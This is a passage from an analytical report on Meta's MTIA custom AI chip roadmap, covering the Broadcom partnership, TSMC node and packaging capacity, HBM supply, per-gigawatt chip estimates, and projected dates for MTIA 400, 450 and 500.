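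MTIA 500 is easier to call a new generation because Meta divides its compute differently and adds memory. Memory bandwidth grows by 50% from MTIA 450 to MTIA 500, compared with 100% from MTIA 400 to MTIA 450, while 16-bit compute grows by 43%, compared with 17%. xpu.pub finds that the two steps are equally large, which is only roughly true. Ma and colleagues report that Meta is keeping the same underlying architecture through MTIA 600, after cancelling the Olympus chip that would have replaced it.

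If MTIA 450 is counted as a revision, Meta plans two new generations after MTIA 300, MTIA 400 and MTIA 500, between early 2026 and the second half of 2027. That is one generation every nine to 11 months, about the same as at Google and Amazon. It is still faster than the 23 months Meta took to get from MTIA 200 to MTIA 300, but much of Meta's lead over other companies comes from counting MTIA 450 as a generation.

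Meta presents smaller steps as the point of its strategy, since it would rather improve a chip repeatedly than make one bet and wait years for the result. xpu.pub agrees that this shortens the gap between new software and the chips that support it. It also compares the plan to Intel's attempt to get through five process nodes in four years, which likewise followed a slow period. Like Meta's smaller steps, some of Intel's five nodes were refinements of earlier ones.

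Constellation Research's *Meta launches new set of AI chips* calls Meta's approach to producing chips the biggest takeaway from the announcement, but, like The Decoder, it confuses the time between releases with the time needed to develop a chip. StorageReview's *Meta’s MTIA Roadmap* is more cautious and describes MTIA 450 and 500 as the first large-scale tests of whether quick revisions can keep Meta's chips ahead of GPUs for inference.

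### A late fault in a shared part

Reusing chiplet designs makes a chip less likely to need a respin. Suppose each new design has a 30% chance of a fault that Meta can fix only by revising the silicon, and that these faults are independent. A chip with three new designs then has a 66% chance of at least one such fault. If two of the three designs are already proven, the chance falls to 30%.

However, a serious fault in a shared chiplet could delay several chips at once. If MTIA 400, 450 and 500 all use the same network chiplet, for example, Meta would have to correct only that chiplet, but it couldn't finish any of the three packages without it. Revising and remanufacturing it could take the full six months between releases. A fault in the shared rack could also delay several chips, but Meta could replace a cable or a cooling part without waiting for new silicon.

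The chance that a part has undiscovered problems depends on how long it has been in use. If the network chiplets come from MTIA 300 with few changes, they have been running in production since early 2026, and Meta has probably found their worst problems. The newer host chiplet and 72-chip rack first appear with MTIA 400, which Meta planned to start manufacturing in September 2026.

Manufacture and packaging take four to six months, so large numbers of MTIA 400 chips won't be available until early 2027. Meta expected to finish designing MTIA 500 in October 2026, so it will have completed the designs of two successors before it has run MTIA 400 on a large scale. Lab tests can catch many faults before then, but the deadlock on MTIA 200 was found only after the chip had entered service. If a similar fault appeared in a part that MTIA 400 shares with its successors, and firmware could fix it as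 on MTIA 200, Meta could apply the fix to all three chips. A correction that required new silicon would come too late for the first versions of MTIA 450 and MTIA 500.

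## What Broadcom and TSMC do, and what could hold up supply

On April 14, 2026, Meta announced that it would develop several more generations of MTIA with Broadcom, which had already helped design the current ones. *Meta Partners With Broadcom to Co-Develop Custom AI Silicon* (Meta, 2026) lists Broadcom's share of the work as chip design, advanced packaging and networking. The agreement starts with a commitment to more than one gigawatt of chips, which Meta calls the first phase of a multi-gigawatt rollout.

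Meta's announcement gives no end date for the partnership and doesn't mention a process node. TrendForce's *TSMC 1Q Profit Seen Up ~50% to Record* (2026) summarizes press reports that include both details. Reuters reported that the partnership now runs through 2029, and the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times reported that the partners' first 2-nanometer chip could arrive as early as the first half of 2027.

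### Broadcom's share of the work

As the design partner, Broadcom most likely does much of the work of turning Meta's architecture into a layout and fitting the pieces into one package. The agreement builds on Broadcom's XPU platform, its technology for making custom accelerators. Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom has also helped build Google's AI chips and is developing chips with OpenAI. Broadcom can presumably reuse some circuits and experience across these customers.

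Broadcom's Ethernet technology will also connect Meta's AI clusters. The 72 MTIA 400 chips in a rack already communicate over Ethernet, according to ServeTheHome, which requires switches. Broadcom sells a switch chip for this purpose, the Tomahawk Ultra. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that customers began deploying it in the quarter that ended on August 2. Meta hasn't said whose switches are in its racks, but if they are Broadcom's, a shortage of them could delay the deployment of finished MTIA chips.

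The agreement came too late to change much in the four chips Meta announced in March, because three of them were past tape-out or close to it. For those four, it mostly affects how many Meta can get, but it could shape later chips from the start. If Meta kept releasing a chip every six months after MTIA 500, four more would arrive by the end of 2029.

Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, had sat on Meta's board for two years. Because of the size of the new agreement, he agreed to leave the board and advise Meta on its chip road map instead. The conflict of interest is smaller but remains, because he still runs the supplier whose products that road map calls for.

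### How many chips make a gigawatt

Companies measure large orders of AI hardware by the electrical power the hardware needs, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta doubles down on partnership with Broadcom on custom AI processors* (2026) explains. A gigawatt therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of chips or a fixed amount of computing. A rough estimate for MTIA 400 needs four assumptions:

- Meta uses exactly one gigawatt, all of it for MTIA 400.
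- Each module draws its full rated power of 1,200 watts.
- The modules account for 70% of the computing equipment's power, and the rest goes to CPUs, switches, fans and power conversion. The share is similar in Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks, where the GPUs account for about 86 of roughly 120 kilowatts.
- Cooling and other building systems add 10% to the power of the computing equipment.

The result also depends on what the companies count towards the gigawatt, which Meta's announcement doesn't specify:

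| What the gigawatt covers | Power for the modules | MTIA 400 modules | Racks of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The modules alone | 1,000 MW | 833,000 | 11,600 |
| All computing equipment | 700 MW | 583,000 | 8,100 |
| The whole data center | 636 MW | 530,000 | 7,400 |

The middle row, at a little under 600,000 modules, is probably the closest. The number would be higher if the chips drew less than their rated power. It would be lower with newer chips, since the same 700 megawatts would run 500,000 MTIA 450 modules or about 412,000 MTIA 500 modules.

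The hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips that Meta had deployed by March 2026 needed little power by comparison. If 300,000 of them were MTIA 200s, at 90 watts each, they would draw 27 megawatts, about 4% of the 700 megawatts in the middle row. A gigawatt is still a modest part of Meta's total, since the company planned to deploy seven gigawatts of computing infrastructure in 2026 alone, according to Paul and colleagues.

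A person familiar with the agreement told Bloomberg that the whole rollout would be worth billions of dollars (*Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board*, 2026). Broadcom's figures allow a more specific guess. In September, Tan told analysts that Broadcom would ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors over two years, and he tied that sum to 30 gigawatts of computing. That works out at almost $12 billion per gigawatt, or about $20,000 for each module in the middle row, including Broadcom's networking chips. Other customers account for most of this average, so Meta's price could be quite different.

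### Which chip will use the 2-nanometer process

Commercial Times reported that Broadcom would design the compute die for an MTIA chip that would use HBM4, the generation after the HBM3e in MTIA 300 and MTIA 400. The exact chip is undisclosed, but the description could fit either MTIA 450 or MTIA 500.

The date and the memory both favor MTIA 450, which Meta plans to deploy in the first half of 2027. MTIA 400 gets 9.2 TB/s from eight HBM3e stacks, or 1.15 TB/s from each. If MTIA 450 also has eight stacks, each has to deliver 2.3 TB/s, twice as much. HBM4 could provide that at the same speed per connection, because it has twice as many data connections per stack as HBM3e.

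The power figures, however, suggest MTIA 500. A newer node normally lets a chip do more work per watt, but 16-bit compute per watt improves only with MTIA 500, not with MTIA 450. This isn't strong evidence, because MTIA 450 also has to power much faster memory and more four-bit arithmetic. MTIA 450 is still the more likely candidate, but "as early as" the first half of 2027 doesn't rule out a chip that arrives later that year.

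### What TSMC makes

TSMC has made every MTIA chip so far, on progressively newer nodes. Meta has confirmed the nodes only up to MTIA 300, whose node it disclosed at Hot Chips in August. Earlier, at the time of the Broadcom agreement, sources in the Taiwanese press were still guessing that MTIA 300 used a 3- or 4-nanometer node.

Some information about MTIA 400 comes from TrendForce's January 2026 report *Meta’s MTIA-3 AI Chip Reportedly Tipped for 2H26 Debut*, which uses older names. It summarized what supply-chain sources had told Commercial Times about two chips, "MTIA-2" and "MTIA-3". MTIA-2 was already in production for a debut in the first half of the year, so it is very probably MTIA 300. MTIA-3 was due in the second half and had an additional system-on-chip (SoC). That matches MTIA 400, which has a separate SoC chiplet for its connection to the server's CPU.

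The table follows this reading:

| | Process node | Packaging | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 | 7 nm | – | LPDDR |
| MTIA 200 | 5 nm | – | LPDDR |
| MTIA 300 | 3 nm for compute, 5 nm for input and output | Reportedly CoWoS-S | HBM3e |
| MTIA 400 | Reportedly 3 nm | Reportedly CoWoS | HBM3e, eight stacks |
| MTIA 450 | Undisclosed, possibly 2 nm | Undisclosed | Probably HBM4 |
| MTIA 500 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Probably HBM4 or newer |
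| First 2 nm chip | 2 nm | Reportedly CoWoS-L | Reportedly HBM4 |

In CoWoS-S, the chiplets and memory stacks sit on a single piece of silicon, which is hard to make in large sizes. CoWoS-L makes larger packages practical by using a base of cheaper material, with small silicon bridges embedded only where the wiring has to be very dense.

Commercial Times also reported that Meta would move the 2-nanometer design to another TSMC technology, SoIC, a year later. SoIC bonds chips directly on top of one another, and Meta would use it to combine a 2-nanometer compute chip with 3-nanometer silicon for input and output. The move would come in 2028 at the earliest, after MTIA 500.

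Packaging may limit the supply of MTIA 400 more than its node does. According to the supply-chain sources, the chip is so large that only eight fit on each packaging wafer. At that rate, 583,000 chips would take about 73,000 wafers, before counting any that TSMC has to discard. A faulty package is also expensive because it can waste good compute chiplets and eight stacks of HBM.

### Paying for capacity before the tests are done

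Culpium's figures, with payment six months before manufacturing starts and finished chips four to six months after that, give roughly these dates for Meta's next two chips:

| | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips needed | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| Manufacturing starts | September to November 2026 | June to August 2027 |
| Payment for capacity | March to May 2026 | December 2026 to February 2027 |
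| First samples | September 2026 | January to April 2027 (estimate) |

The estimate for MTIA 500's samples assumes a design ready in October 2026 and a tape-out of three to six months. In both cases, Meta would probably have to pay before it could test any chips. Even if Meta didn't need MTIA 450 until June 2027, it would have to pay between June and August 2026, before the first samples arrived.

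A company that releases one chip every two years can finish testing before it books capacity, then wait up to a year for the chips. If Meta did that, each chip would reach its data centers when the next two were already due. Meta could still keep a six-month cadence by delaying every chip equally, but the chips would be older when they arrived, which would defeat much of the purpose.

If the samples have a fault and the chip needs a respin, Meta will already have paid for wafers it can't use. The delay could also be longer than the respin, because TSMC might not have capacity for the corrected chip as soon as it's ready.

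Meta could reduce the loss by using the reserved capacity to make more of an older chip. This works best if both chips use the same node and similar packaging. For example, if MTIA 450 used the same 3-nanometer process as MTIA 400, Meta could make extra MTIA 400 chips and install them in the same racks. But if MTIA 450 is the 2-nanometer chip, Meta couldn't use the reserved wafers for MTIA 400.

Meta may not make all these reservations itself. Broadcom reports shipments of MTIA chips, so it probably buys the wafers and packaging from TSMC and sells Meta the finished chips. In that case, Meta's commitment of more than a gigawatt lets Broadcom reserve capacity for MTIA years ahead, before anyone knows which chip will use it.

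### How scarce TSMC's capacity is

By early 2026, customers had booked nearly all of TSMC's 2-nanometer capacity for two years, according to Culpium. In April, analysts told Reuters that demand for TSMC's 3-nanometer node and advanced packaging still exceeded supply, TrendForce reported. Meta's current and upcoming chips depend on both nodes and on advanced packaging.

Demand kept growing during the rest of the year. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026) reported at the end of November that Nvidia, which also relies on TSMC, had more than doubled its quarterly revenue to $115.8 billion. Such growth requires many more chips, so TSMC and its suppliers have evidently expanded. But there is little reason to think customers can now get leading-edge wafers or packaging at short notice.

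Similarly, Tan said in September that Broadcom had secured enough supply to double its AI chip revenue to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027, which began in November 2026, and to double it again the year after. According to CRN, he added that demand exceeded this forecast and that Broadcom was trying to obtain more supply. This is mostly good news for Meta, since its partner has capacity for a large expansion, but it is unclear how much of that capacity is for MTIA.

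Broadcom is also short of substrates, which form the bottom layer of a chip package and connect it to the circuit board. Tan expects a facility in Singapore to relieve some of the shortage during fiscal 2027. In the same period, Meta needs large numbers of MTIA 450 chips and starts manufacturing MTIA 500.

### Meta's place among Broadcom's customers

Broadcom has discussed Meta with investors several times since the roadmap appeared to be in trouble in February. In March, Tan said he expected a big boost from the next MTIA chip, although some analysts had doubts about its development (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In June, Broadcom included Meta among the customers with large long-term agreements and said it expected several of those agreements to grow to multiple gigawatts in 2027, according to the summary in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

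Another summary of the June call, by VectorShift, puts Meta's agreement at three gigawatts of MTIA. This would fit Meta's description of "multiple gigawatts over time", but the figure comes from a single secondary source. If it is right and all three gigawatts went to MTIA 400, then by the estimate above Meta would get about 1.75 million modules.

In its latest results, released on September 2, Broadcom (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $29.6 billion, up 86% from a year earlier. On the call with analysts, Tan said of Meta, "we expect production shipments of its custom MTIA accelerator," according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026). He didn't say in that statement which MTIA chip he meant or how many Broadcom would ship.

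The shipments may not have been the new inference chips. Tan seems to have been describing the quarter that ended around the start of November. That is too soon for finished MTIA 400 chips if Meta started manufacturing them in September as planned. Broadcom may have been shipping MTIA 300 instead, or it may have started some MTIA 400 wafers earlier than Meta's plan suggests.

Tan was much more specific about Broadcom's other customers. He expects Anthropic to deploy about five gigawatts of Google's chips in 2027 and possibly another ten in 2028. OpenAI is to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of its own chip in 2027 and more than five after that. In March, Tan expected just over three gigawatts for Anthropic in 2027, so his forecast grew by more than half in six months.

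According to CRN, Tan expects Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest customer for custom accelerators and OpenAI its second largest. Meta would therefore rank third at best. Contracts probably determine most deliveries, so Meta wouldn't necessarily lose its place if supply ran short. But it would have less influence than the larger customers if it wanted extra chips or had to move a delayed one to a later slot.

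As of December 5, 2026, Broadcom's most recent quarterly statement about Meta was from its September call. Broadcom has scheduled its next results for December 9, EconoTimes reports.

### Memory

Meta switched from LPDDR to HBM with MTIA 300, so it now competes for HBM with Nvidia, AMD, Google and nearly every other maker of AI accelerators. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all HBM.

Each new chip needs more or faster HBM than the last, but it also draws more power, so Meta can install fewer of them per gigawatt. The table uses the earlier assumption that 700 megawatts of each gigawatt go to the modules. It also assumes that MTIA 450 and 500 have eight HBM stacks, like MTIA 400:

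| | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules per gigawatt | 583,000 | 500,000 | 412,000 |
| HBM per gigawatt (million GB) | 168 | 144 | 158–211 |
| Capacity of each stack (GB) | 36 | 36 | 48–64 |
| Bandwidth of each stack (TB/s) | 1.15 | 2.3 | 3.45 |

The amount of memory per gigawatt changes fairly little, except with the largest version of MTIA 500, but each of the three chips would need a different type of stack. MTIA 500's stacks would have to be three times as fast as MTIA 400's. The HBM4 standard provides for 2 TB/s per stack, so MTIA 500 would need a much faster version of HBM4 or the generation after it. With more stacks, each could be slower.

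Meta can reuse racks, software and probably some chiplets from one chip to the next, but by this estimate it can't reuse leftover memory, because HBM3e bought for MTIA 400 would be too slow for MTIA 450. Memory makers also usually need time to produce a new generation in large quantities, so Meta's newest chip would need the newest and scarcest HBM.

When Meta announced the roadmap in March, Song told CNBC that the company was "absolutely worried about HBM supply" but believed it had secured enough for the chips it planned to deploy, TrendForce reported. He wouldn't say whether Meta had signed long-term contracts with memory makers.

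By July, Meta had at least one such contract, a multi-year agreement with Samsung for memory chips. Paul and colleagues reported that an internal memo mentioned it, along with agreements with Sandisk for flash storage and Sumitomo Electric for fiber-optic equipment. They don't say whether the Samsung agreement covers HBM, ordinary server memory or both, or how much of either is for MTIA. The agreement makes Song's assurance more credible, but it doesn't show that Meta has enough HBM for MTIA 450 and 500.

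Broadcom can't do much about the memory shortage because it doesn't supply memory to its customers. Meta probably has to obtain the HBM itself and get it to the packaging line on time. If the HBM is late, TSMC can't finish the package, even if the compute chiplets are ready. Tan said in September that the shortage could keep customers from deploying chips that Broadcom had already delivered.

Even if Meta gets all the memory it needs, the shortage could make MTIA more expensive. By July, memory prices had risen so much that companies such as Apple were raising their own prices. Nvidia's and AMD's chips need HBM too, so they probably won't gain an advantage. But as memory makes up more of a chip's cost, Meta saves proportionally less by designing the rest itself.

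Finished chips can also arrive before there is anywhere to install them. Tan said delays in data center construction were one reason for Broadcom's cautious forecast, and that the company could ship significantly more. Broadcom's shipments are therefore an upper limit on the number of chips Meta has deployed.

### Other design partners

Broadcom is the only design partner Meta named when it announced the four chips. Reports from Taiwan mention several others, but those reports rely on unnamed industry sources.

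According to the supply-chain sources in the January report, Global Unichip Corp. (GUC), a chip-design company affiliated with TSMC, was to handle packaging and wafer processing for MTIA-3, which is probably MTIA 400. They said GUC was chosen because of the chip's size and complexity. For MTIA-2, they named Broadcom as the provider of design services for both compute and input/output.

Paul and colleagues report that Meta is working with Broadcom to design MTIA 400. This is consistent with the earlier report, since Broadcom could help with the design while GUC manages production at TSMC. The sources also said MTIA-3 had taped out in the third quarter of 2025. That fits Meta's statement in March 2026 that it had finished testing MTIA 400, which makes the rest of the sources' account somewhat more credible.

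The evidence on MediaTek and Qualcomm is thinner. Liu (2026), in *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google*, cites industry sources who expect Qualcomm and Broadcom to remain key partners of Meta. The sources also say Arm is involved and describe MediaTek as a clear partner among Taiwan's chip designers. They were discussing Meta's purchases of AI chips for its data centers in general, so some of these companies may supply something other than MTIA. This evidence doesn't link any of them to a particular MTIA chip.

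A second design partner could make the six-month cadence easier to keep. Each partner could support one of Meta's parallel design teams, and if the partners had separate reservations at TSMC, a problem at one partner would be less likely to delay every chip. But Meta would have to coordinate more companies, and a new partner might not be able to reuse Broadcom's circuits. A second partner also wouldn't increase the total supply of wafers, packaging or HBM, because any leading-edge MTIA chip would still compete for the same TSMC capacity and memory.

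## MTIA 400, 450 and 500 from July 2026 to the end of 2027

Most of what has become public about the three later chips since March comes from two news stories. In July, Reuters reported on an internal Meta memo about the chip closest to production. In September, Bloomberg reported on Meta's progress with the next two.

### The July memo on MTIA 400

The memo uses only a code name, Iris. Paul and colleagues identify Iris as one of the four chips from the March announcement without giving its number, but it has to be MTIA 400. It can't be MTIA 300, which had been in production use since the first quarter, because Meta wasn't going to start manufacturing Iris until September. The other two chips have different code names, which 杨 gives as Arke for MTIA 450 and Astrid for MTIA 500.

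Meta wrote on March 11 that it had finished testing MTIA 400 in its labs. Four months later, in their report on the memo, Paul and colleagues presented Meta's completion of six weeks of bug testing as news. Both statements probably refer to the same tests. Sources in Taiwan's supply chain dated the chip's tape-out to the third quarter of 2025, and first samples usually arrive three to six months after tape-out. If they arrived by late January 2026, Meta had time for six weeks of testing before its March announcement.

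Meta may instead have run a second round of tests between March and July, perhaps on complete racks or on a corrected version of the chip. Paul and colleagues mention no correction, so one round of tests is the simpler explanation.

In that case, about six months passed between the end of testing and the planned start of manufacturing. TSMC's customers pay about six months ahead, so Meta may have waited for the test results before placing its order. TSMC may also have had no earlier slot. Meta would have to skip that wait to meet its dates for MTIA 450 and 500.

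If manufacturing began in September as planned, the first large batches should be ready between January and March 2027. If The Decoder was right in March that MTIA 400 was already going into data centers, those chips can only have been a small number for testing.

### Twelve samples of MTIA 450

Meta received its first 12 samples of MTIA 450 from TSMC on September 1, and Bloomberg reported the early results two weeks later. *Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's story, saying that the samples performed within 2% to 3% of Meta's simulations. Engineers immediately ran Meta's own models on them, along with models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

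Engineers simulate a chip before it is built to predict how fast it will run. If the simulation predicted 1,000 tokens per second for a model, for example, the samples would have produced between 970 and 1,030. A match this close helps Meta plan, because it can work out how many chips it needs before it has them. It doesn't show that MTIA 450 is better than a competitor's chip, since a simulation can also predict a slow chip's speed accurately.

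Twelve chips are also too few to reveal rare faults. A fault that affects one chip in 100 has about an 11% chance of appearing on at least one of 12 samples, and a fault that affects one chip in 1,000 has about a 1% chance. Faults this rare, such as the deadlock on MTIA 200, still matter in a large fleet.

The samples also fill only three of a rack's 18 trays, so Meta needs more before it can test how a full scale-up domain behaves under load. Its experience with MTIA 400 in the same rack should help, but MTIA 450 has faster memory and draws more power. Song expected months of debugging.

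According to 杨, Song also said that the new chips run AI models more efficiently than the products Nvidia currently ships, because Meta did so much of the engineering itself. *Meta:明年上半年將部署AI晶片Arke* (2026), a news summary by the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, describes this as something Meta expects, both per watt and per dollar. That is the safer reading, because the chip had been in the lab for two weeks. Song was comparing the chips with what Nvidia sold in September 2026, but MTIA 450 will enter service in 2027.

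According to 杨, Song called the series Meta's workhorse for general inference. Meta isn't aiming it at the market for extremely fast inference, where response time matters most. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research group, tells the chip team what future models will need.

### "Early 2027" and "the first half of 2027"

In March, Meta scheduled mass deployment of MTIA 450 for early 2027. In September, it said it would start using the chip in its data centers in the first half of 2027. The September statement is compatible with the March schedule but weaker, because Meta could meet it as late as the end of June and with only an initial deployment.

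The time needed for manufacture suggests a date closer to June. Manufacture and packaging take four to six months, which leaves this much time for debugging after the samples arrived:

| First large batch ready by | Manufacture has to start by | Time for debugging |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2027 | End of September to end of November 2026 | 1 to 3 months |
| End of June 2027 | End of December 2026 to end of February 2027 | 4 to 6 months |

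Song's "months" of debugging fit the second row better. Meta could still meet the earlier date by starting manufacture before it had finished debugging, at the risk of producing faulty chips. It may have done so, since 杨 reports that output at TSMC was still increasing in September, though that could also refer to further samples.

Meta's earlier chips support the same conclusion. MTIA 200 took less than nine months to go from first silicon into production, and at that pace MTIA 450 would be in use by the end of May. MTIA 300 took at least 10 to 12 months, which would put MTIA 450 in use between July and September. However, much of MTIA 300 was new to Meta, while MTIA 450 can use the rack and much of the software for MTIA 400.

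Mass deployment therefore looks achievable in the first half of 2027, though early 2027 looks optimistic. Meta may not have changed its internal schedule, because "early" was already vague. If the chip needs a respin, another three to six months would probably push deployment into the second half of the year.

### The design of MTIA 500

As of September 15, Meta expected to finish designing MTIA 500 in about a month. It plans to have the chip in its data centers by the end of 2027 and to deploy it more widely than MTIA 450.

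Some coverage made MTIA 500 sound closer to release than it is. A subheading in 信報財經新聞 says the chip will be released within the month, although the text below it correctly refers to the end of design work. Gestión's *Meta alista su propio chip de IA, así será “Astrid”* (2026), a Spanish version of Bloomberg's story, names Astrid in its headline, but the chip Meta was testing was Arke.

The MTIA 500 date is better evidence of a delay than the MTIA 450 date. In March, Song put MTIA 500 six months after MTIA 450, in about the third quarter of 2027, and the end of 2027 is about three months later than that. If MTIA 450 has moved from March 2027 to June, both chips are about a quarter late and still six months apart, but if it arrives in March, the interval grows to nine months.

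Meta hasn't missed its published date for MTIA 500, since its technical post gave only the year, 2027. But any further delay would push the chip into 2028.

The schedule leaves little time to fix a serious fault. Samples are due between January and April 2027 and manufacturing is due to start between June and August, so Meta has roughly two to seven months for debugging. It could fit in a respin only if the samples came early and TSMC delivered the corrected chips quickly.

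Yang said Meta wants to focus on speed and throughput (the amount of AI work a chip does in a given time) after MTIA 500. Fiber-optic technology could improve performance further. Song described the road map as very solid and expected Meta's chips to remain competitive with vendors' products over the next few years.

### No confirmation since September

Meta should have started manufacturing MTIA 400 and finished designing MTIA 500 by mid-October. As of December 5, 2026, no news report appears to have confirmed either.

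Meta (2026) published its third-quarter results on October 21 and held a call with analysts. The coverage focused on subjects other than MTIA. Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026) covers legal settlements and AI spending. 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), a Chinese account of the results and the call, focuses on Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. It reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants Muse to use computing power ten times as efficiently within a year.

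MTIA 450 has twice the memory bandwidth of MTIA 400 and draws 17% more power, so most of a tenfold gain would have to come from better models and software.

The lack of news is only weak evidence of a delay. Meta never publicly announced when it would start manufacturing MTIA 400, and it declined to comment when Reuters asked about the memo. It announced both MTIA 200 and MTIA 300 after they were already in service. If it does the same with MTIA 400, it may not announce deployment until 2027.

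### The milestones in one table

The table combines the reported dates with estimates. Where an entry says "probably", the estimate comes from typical durations for tape-out, manufacture and packaging.

| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 (Iris) | MTIA 450 (Arke) | MTIA 500 (Astrid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design finished | Unknown | Third quarter of 2025, according to supply-chain sources | Unknown, probably March to June 2026 | Planned for mid-October 2026, unconfirmed |
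| First samples | By March 2025 | Unknown, probably October 2025 to January 2026 | September 1, 2026 | Unknown, probably January to April 2027 |
| Lab tests finished | Unknown | By March 2026 | Unknown, months of work left in September 2026 | Unknown |
| Start of volume manufacture | Unknown | Planned for September 2026, unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown, probably June to August 2027 |
| Start of production use | January to March 2026 | Unknown | Planned for the first half of 2027 | Planned for the end of 2027 |
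| Mass deployment | Unknown | Unknown, probably early 2027 | Planned in March 2026 for early 2027 | Planned in March 2026 for 2027 |

The date for the first MTIA 300 samples assumes that MTIA 300 was the training chip Reuters described in March 2025. No chip has a known date in every row, so the interval between Meta's chips depends on the milestone used.

### How long the intervals are

The most natural measure is the time between the dates when chips start work in data centers. MTIA 300 was in production use by March 2026, and MTIA 500 is due by December 2027. That is at least 21 months for three steps, or seven months each. If MTIA 300 entered production at the end of January, the average is closer to eight months. Other milestones give different results:

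| Milestone | From | To | Steps | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production use, dates from September | MTIA 300, January to March 2026 | MTIA 500, December 2027 | 3 | 7 to 8 months |
| Production use, dates from March | MTIA 300, January to March 2026 | MTIA 500, about September 2027 | 3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Availability in large numbers | MTIA 400, January to March 2027 | MTIA 500, December 2027 | 2 | 4.5 to 5.5 months |
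| Design finished | MTIA 400, third quarter of 2025 | MTIA 500, mid-October 2026 | 2 | 6 to 8 months |
| First samples | MTIA 300, by March 2025 | MTIA 450, September 2026 | 2 | At least 9 months |

The last row, for samples, gives the longest average and is the only one based entirely on events that have already happened. The other rows all include a planned date for MTIA 500, so they reflect Meta's intentions as much as its performance. However, the samples row covers the period when Meta was developing its first training chip, and it leaves out MTIA 500. Including MTIA 500 might lower the average, because samples in March 2027 would come six months after those of MTIA 450.

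The intervals between chips are also very uneven, which the averages don't show. MTIA 300 entered production in the first quarter of 2026, and MTIA 400 probably won't be available in large numbers until the first quarter of 2027, 10 to 14 months later. The next two chips are also due in 2027, so Meta would go from one new chip in 2026 to three in 2027.

MTIA 400 might therefore be Meta's newest chip for only a few months. If it arrives in March and MTIA 450 follows in June, Meta will then be able to fill the same racks with a chip that generates text up to twice as fast. It could order fewer MTIA 400s and buy MTIA 450s instead. But as long as computing power is scarce, Meta has good reason to install whatever it can get, and MTIA 400 is still useful for recommendation models.

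### How much of Meta's capacity is MTIA

Reuters also reported from the July memo that Meta plans seven gigawatts of computing infrastructure in 2026 and twice that in 2027. It is unclear whether these figures are totals or yearly additions. Paul and colleagues write that Meta plans to "deploy" seven gigawatts in 2026, which suggests additions, but also that it wants to boost its overall computing power to 14 gigawatts, which suggests a total.

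Judging by the cost, the seven gigawatts is more likely a total than the amount added in one year. Duprey (2026) reports in *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027* that Bank of America expects Meta to deploy five to six gigawatts of its own capacity in 2027 for about $200 billion. That is $33–40 billion per gigawatt. At the same price, Meta's planned capital spending of $130–145 billion for 2026 would pay for about three to four and a half gigawatts. To add seven in one year, Meta would have to rent much of the capacity or have paid for it earlier.

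杨 reports that Meta has committed to deploying more than one gigawatt of its own chips over the 12 months from September 2026. This period doesn't match a calendar year, but a rough comparison with 2027 is possible:

| Meaning of 7 and 14 gigawatts | Capacity added in 2027 | Share of one gigawatt of MTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Totals at the end of each year | 7 GW | 14% |
| Additions in each year | 14 GW | 7% |

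Even the lower share would be a large increase. If all the MTIA chips in use in March 2026 were MTIA 200s, even 900,000 of them would draw only about 1% of seven gigawatts.

MTIA's share could rise further after September 2027, when most of the wider rollout of MTIA 500 is due. Song also expects Meta to expand faster once it has deployed the first gigawatt, provided neither the AI market nor demand collapses. But Meta will have had little time to install MTIA 500 by the end of 2027, so other suppliers' chips will almost certainly still make up most of its capacity.

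A chip's share of power doesn't show how much of the work it does. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining MTIA* that Meta hasn't published which chips serve each of its ad models, so nobody outside the company knows how many ad decisions involve MTIA. The best-documented case is Andromeda, the system that narrows tens of millions of ads down to a few thousand candidates for each user. When Meta presented Andromeda in December 2024, it ran on both Nvidia chips and MTIA. By January 2026, Meta had extended it to AMD's chips, which, together with changes to the models, nearly tripled its computing efficiency.

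### Chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google

Meta keeps buying large quantities of GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and Paul and colleagues describe MTIA 400 as an addition to them. Bloomberg reported in March that Meta had recently reached deals worth tens of billions of dollars with leading chipmakers. Broadcom's overall figures suggest that a gigawatt of custom chips costs roughly $12 billion, so Meta's own program is probably much smaller than its GPU purchases.

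Beyond the price of GPUs, adopting the latest ones at Meta's scale "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time", according to the memo. Meta has more control over how its own chips fit its racks and software, and it will need that control because it plans to introduce three new MTIA chips within about a year while also adopting new GPUs.

Google has become another supplier. *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* (Tom's Hardware, October 22) reports that Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) now serve AI models in production at Meta. SGLang and vLLM, the two main open-source programs for serving language models on TPUs, previously relied on Google's JAX framework. New versions work directly with PyTorch, which Meta uses, so most models don't need rewriting.

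TPUs may compete more directly with the later MTIA chips than GPUs do. Meta uses them for inference, the main use planned for MTIA 400, 450 and 500, and its MTIA software also uses PyTorch and vLLM. If an MTIA chip is late, Meta could move some of its work to TPUs with relatively little effort. It would still have to get enough of them, and Google also relies on Broadcom's help with its chips.

Replacements may be hard to find. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on July 29, chief financial officer Susan Li said that Meta was short of computing capacity, expected to remain so for the foreseeable future, and could use more profitably even in its core business. Zuckerberg added that other companies were offering to buy Meta's capacity for significantly more than Meta had paid.

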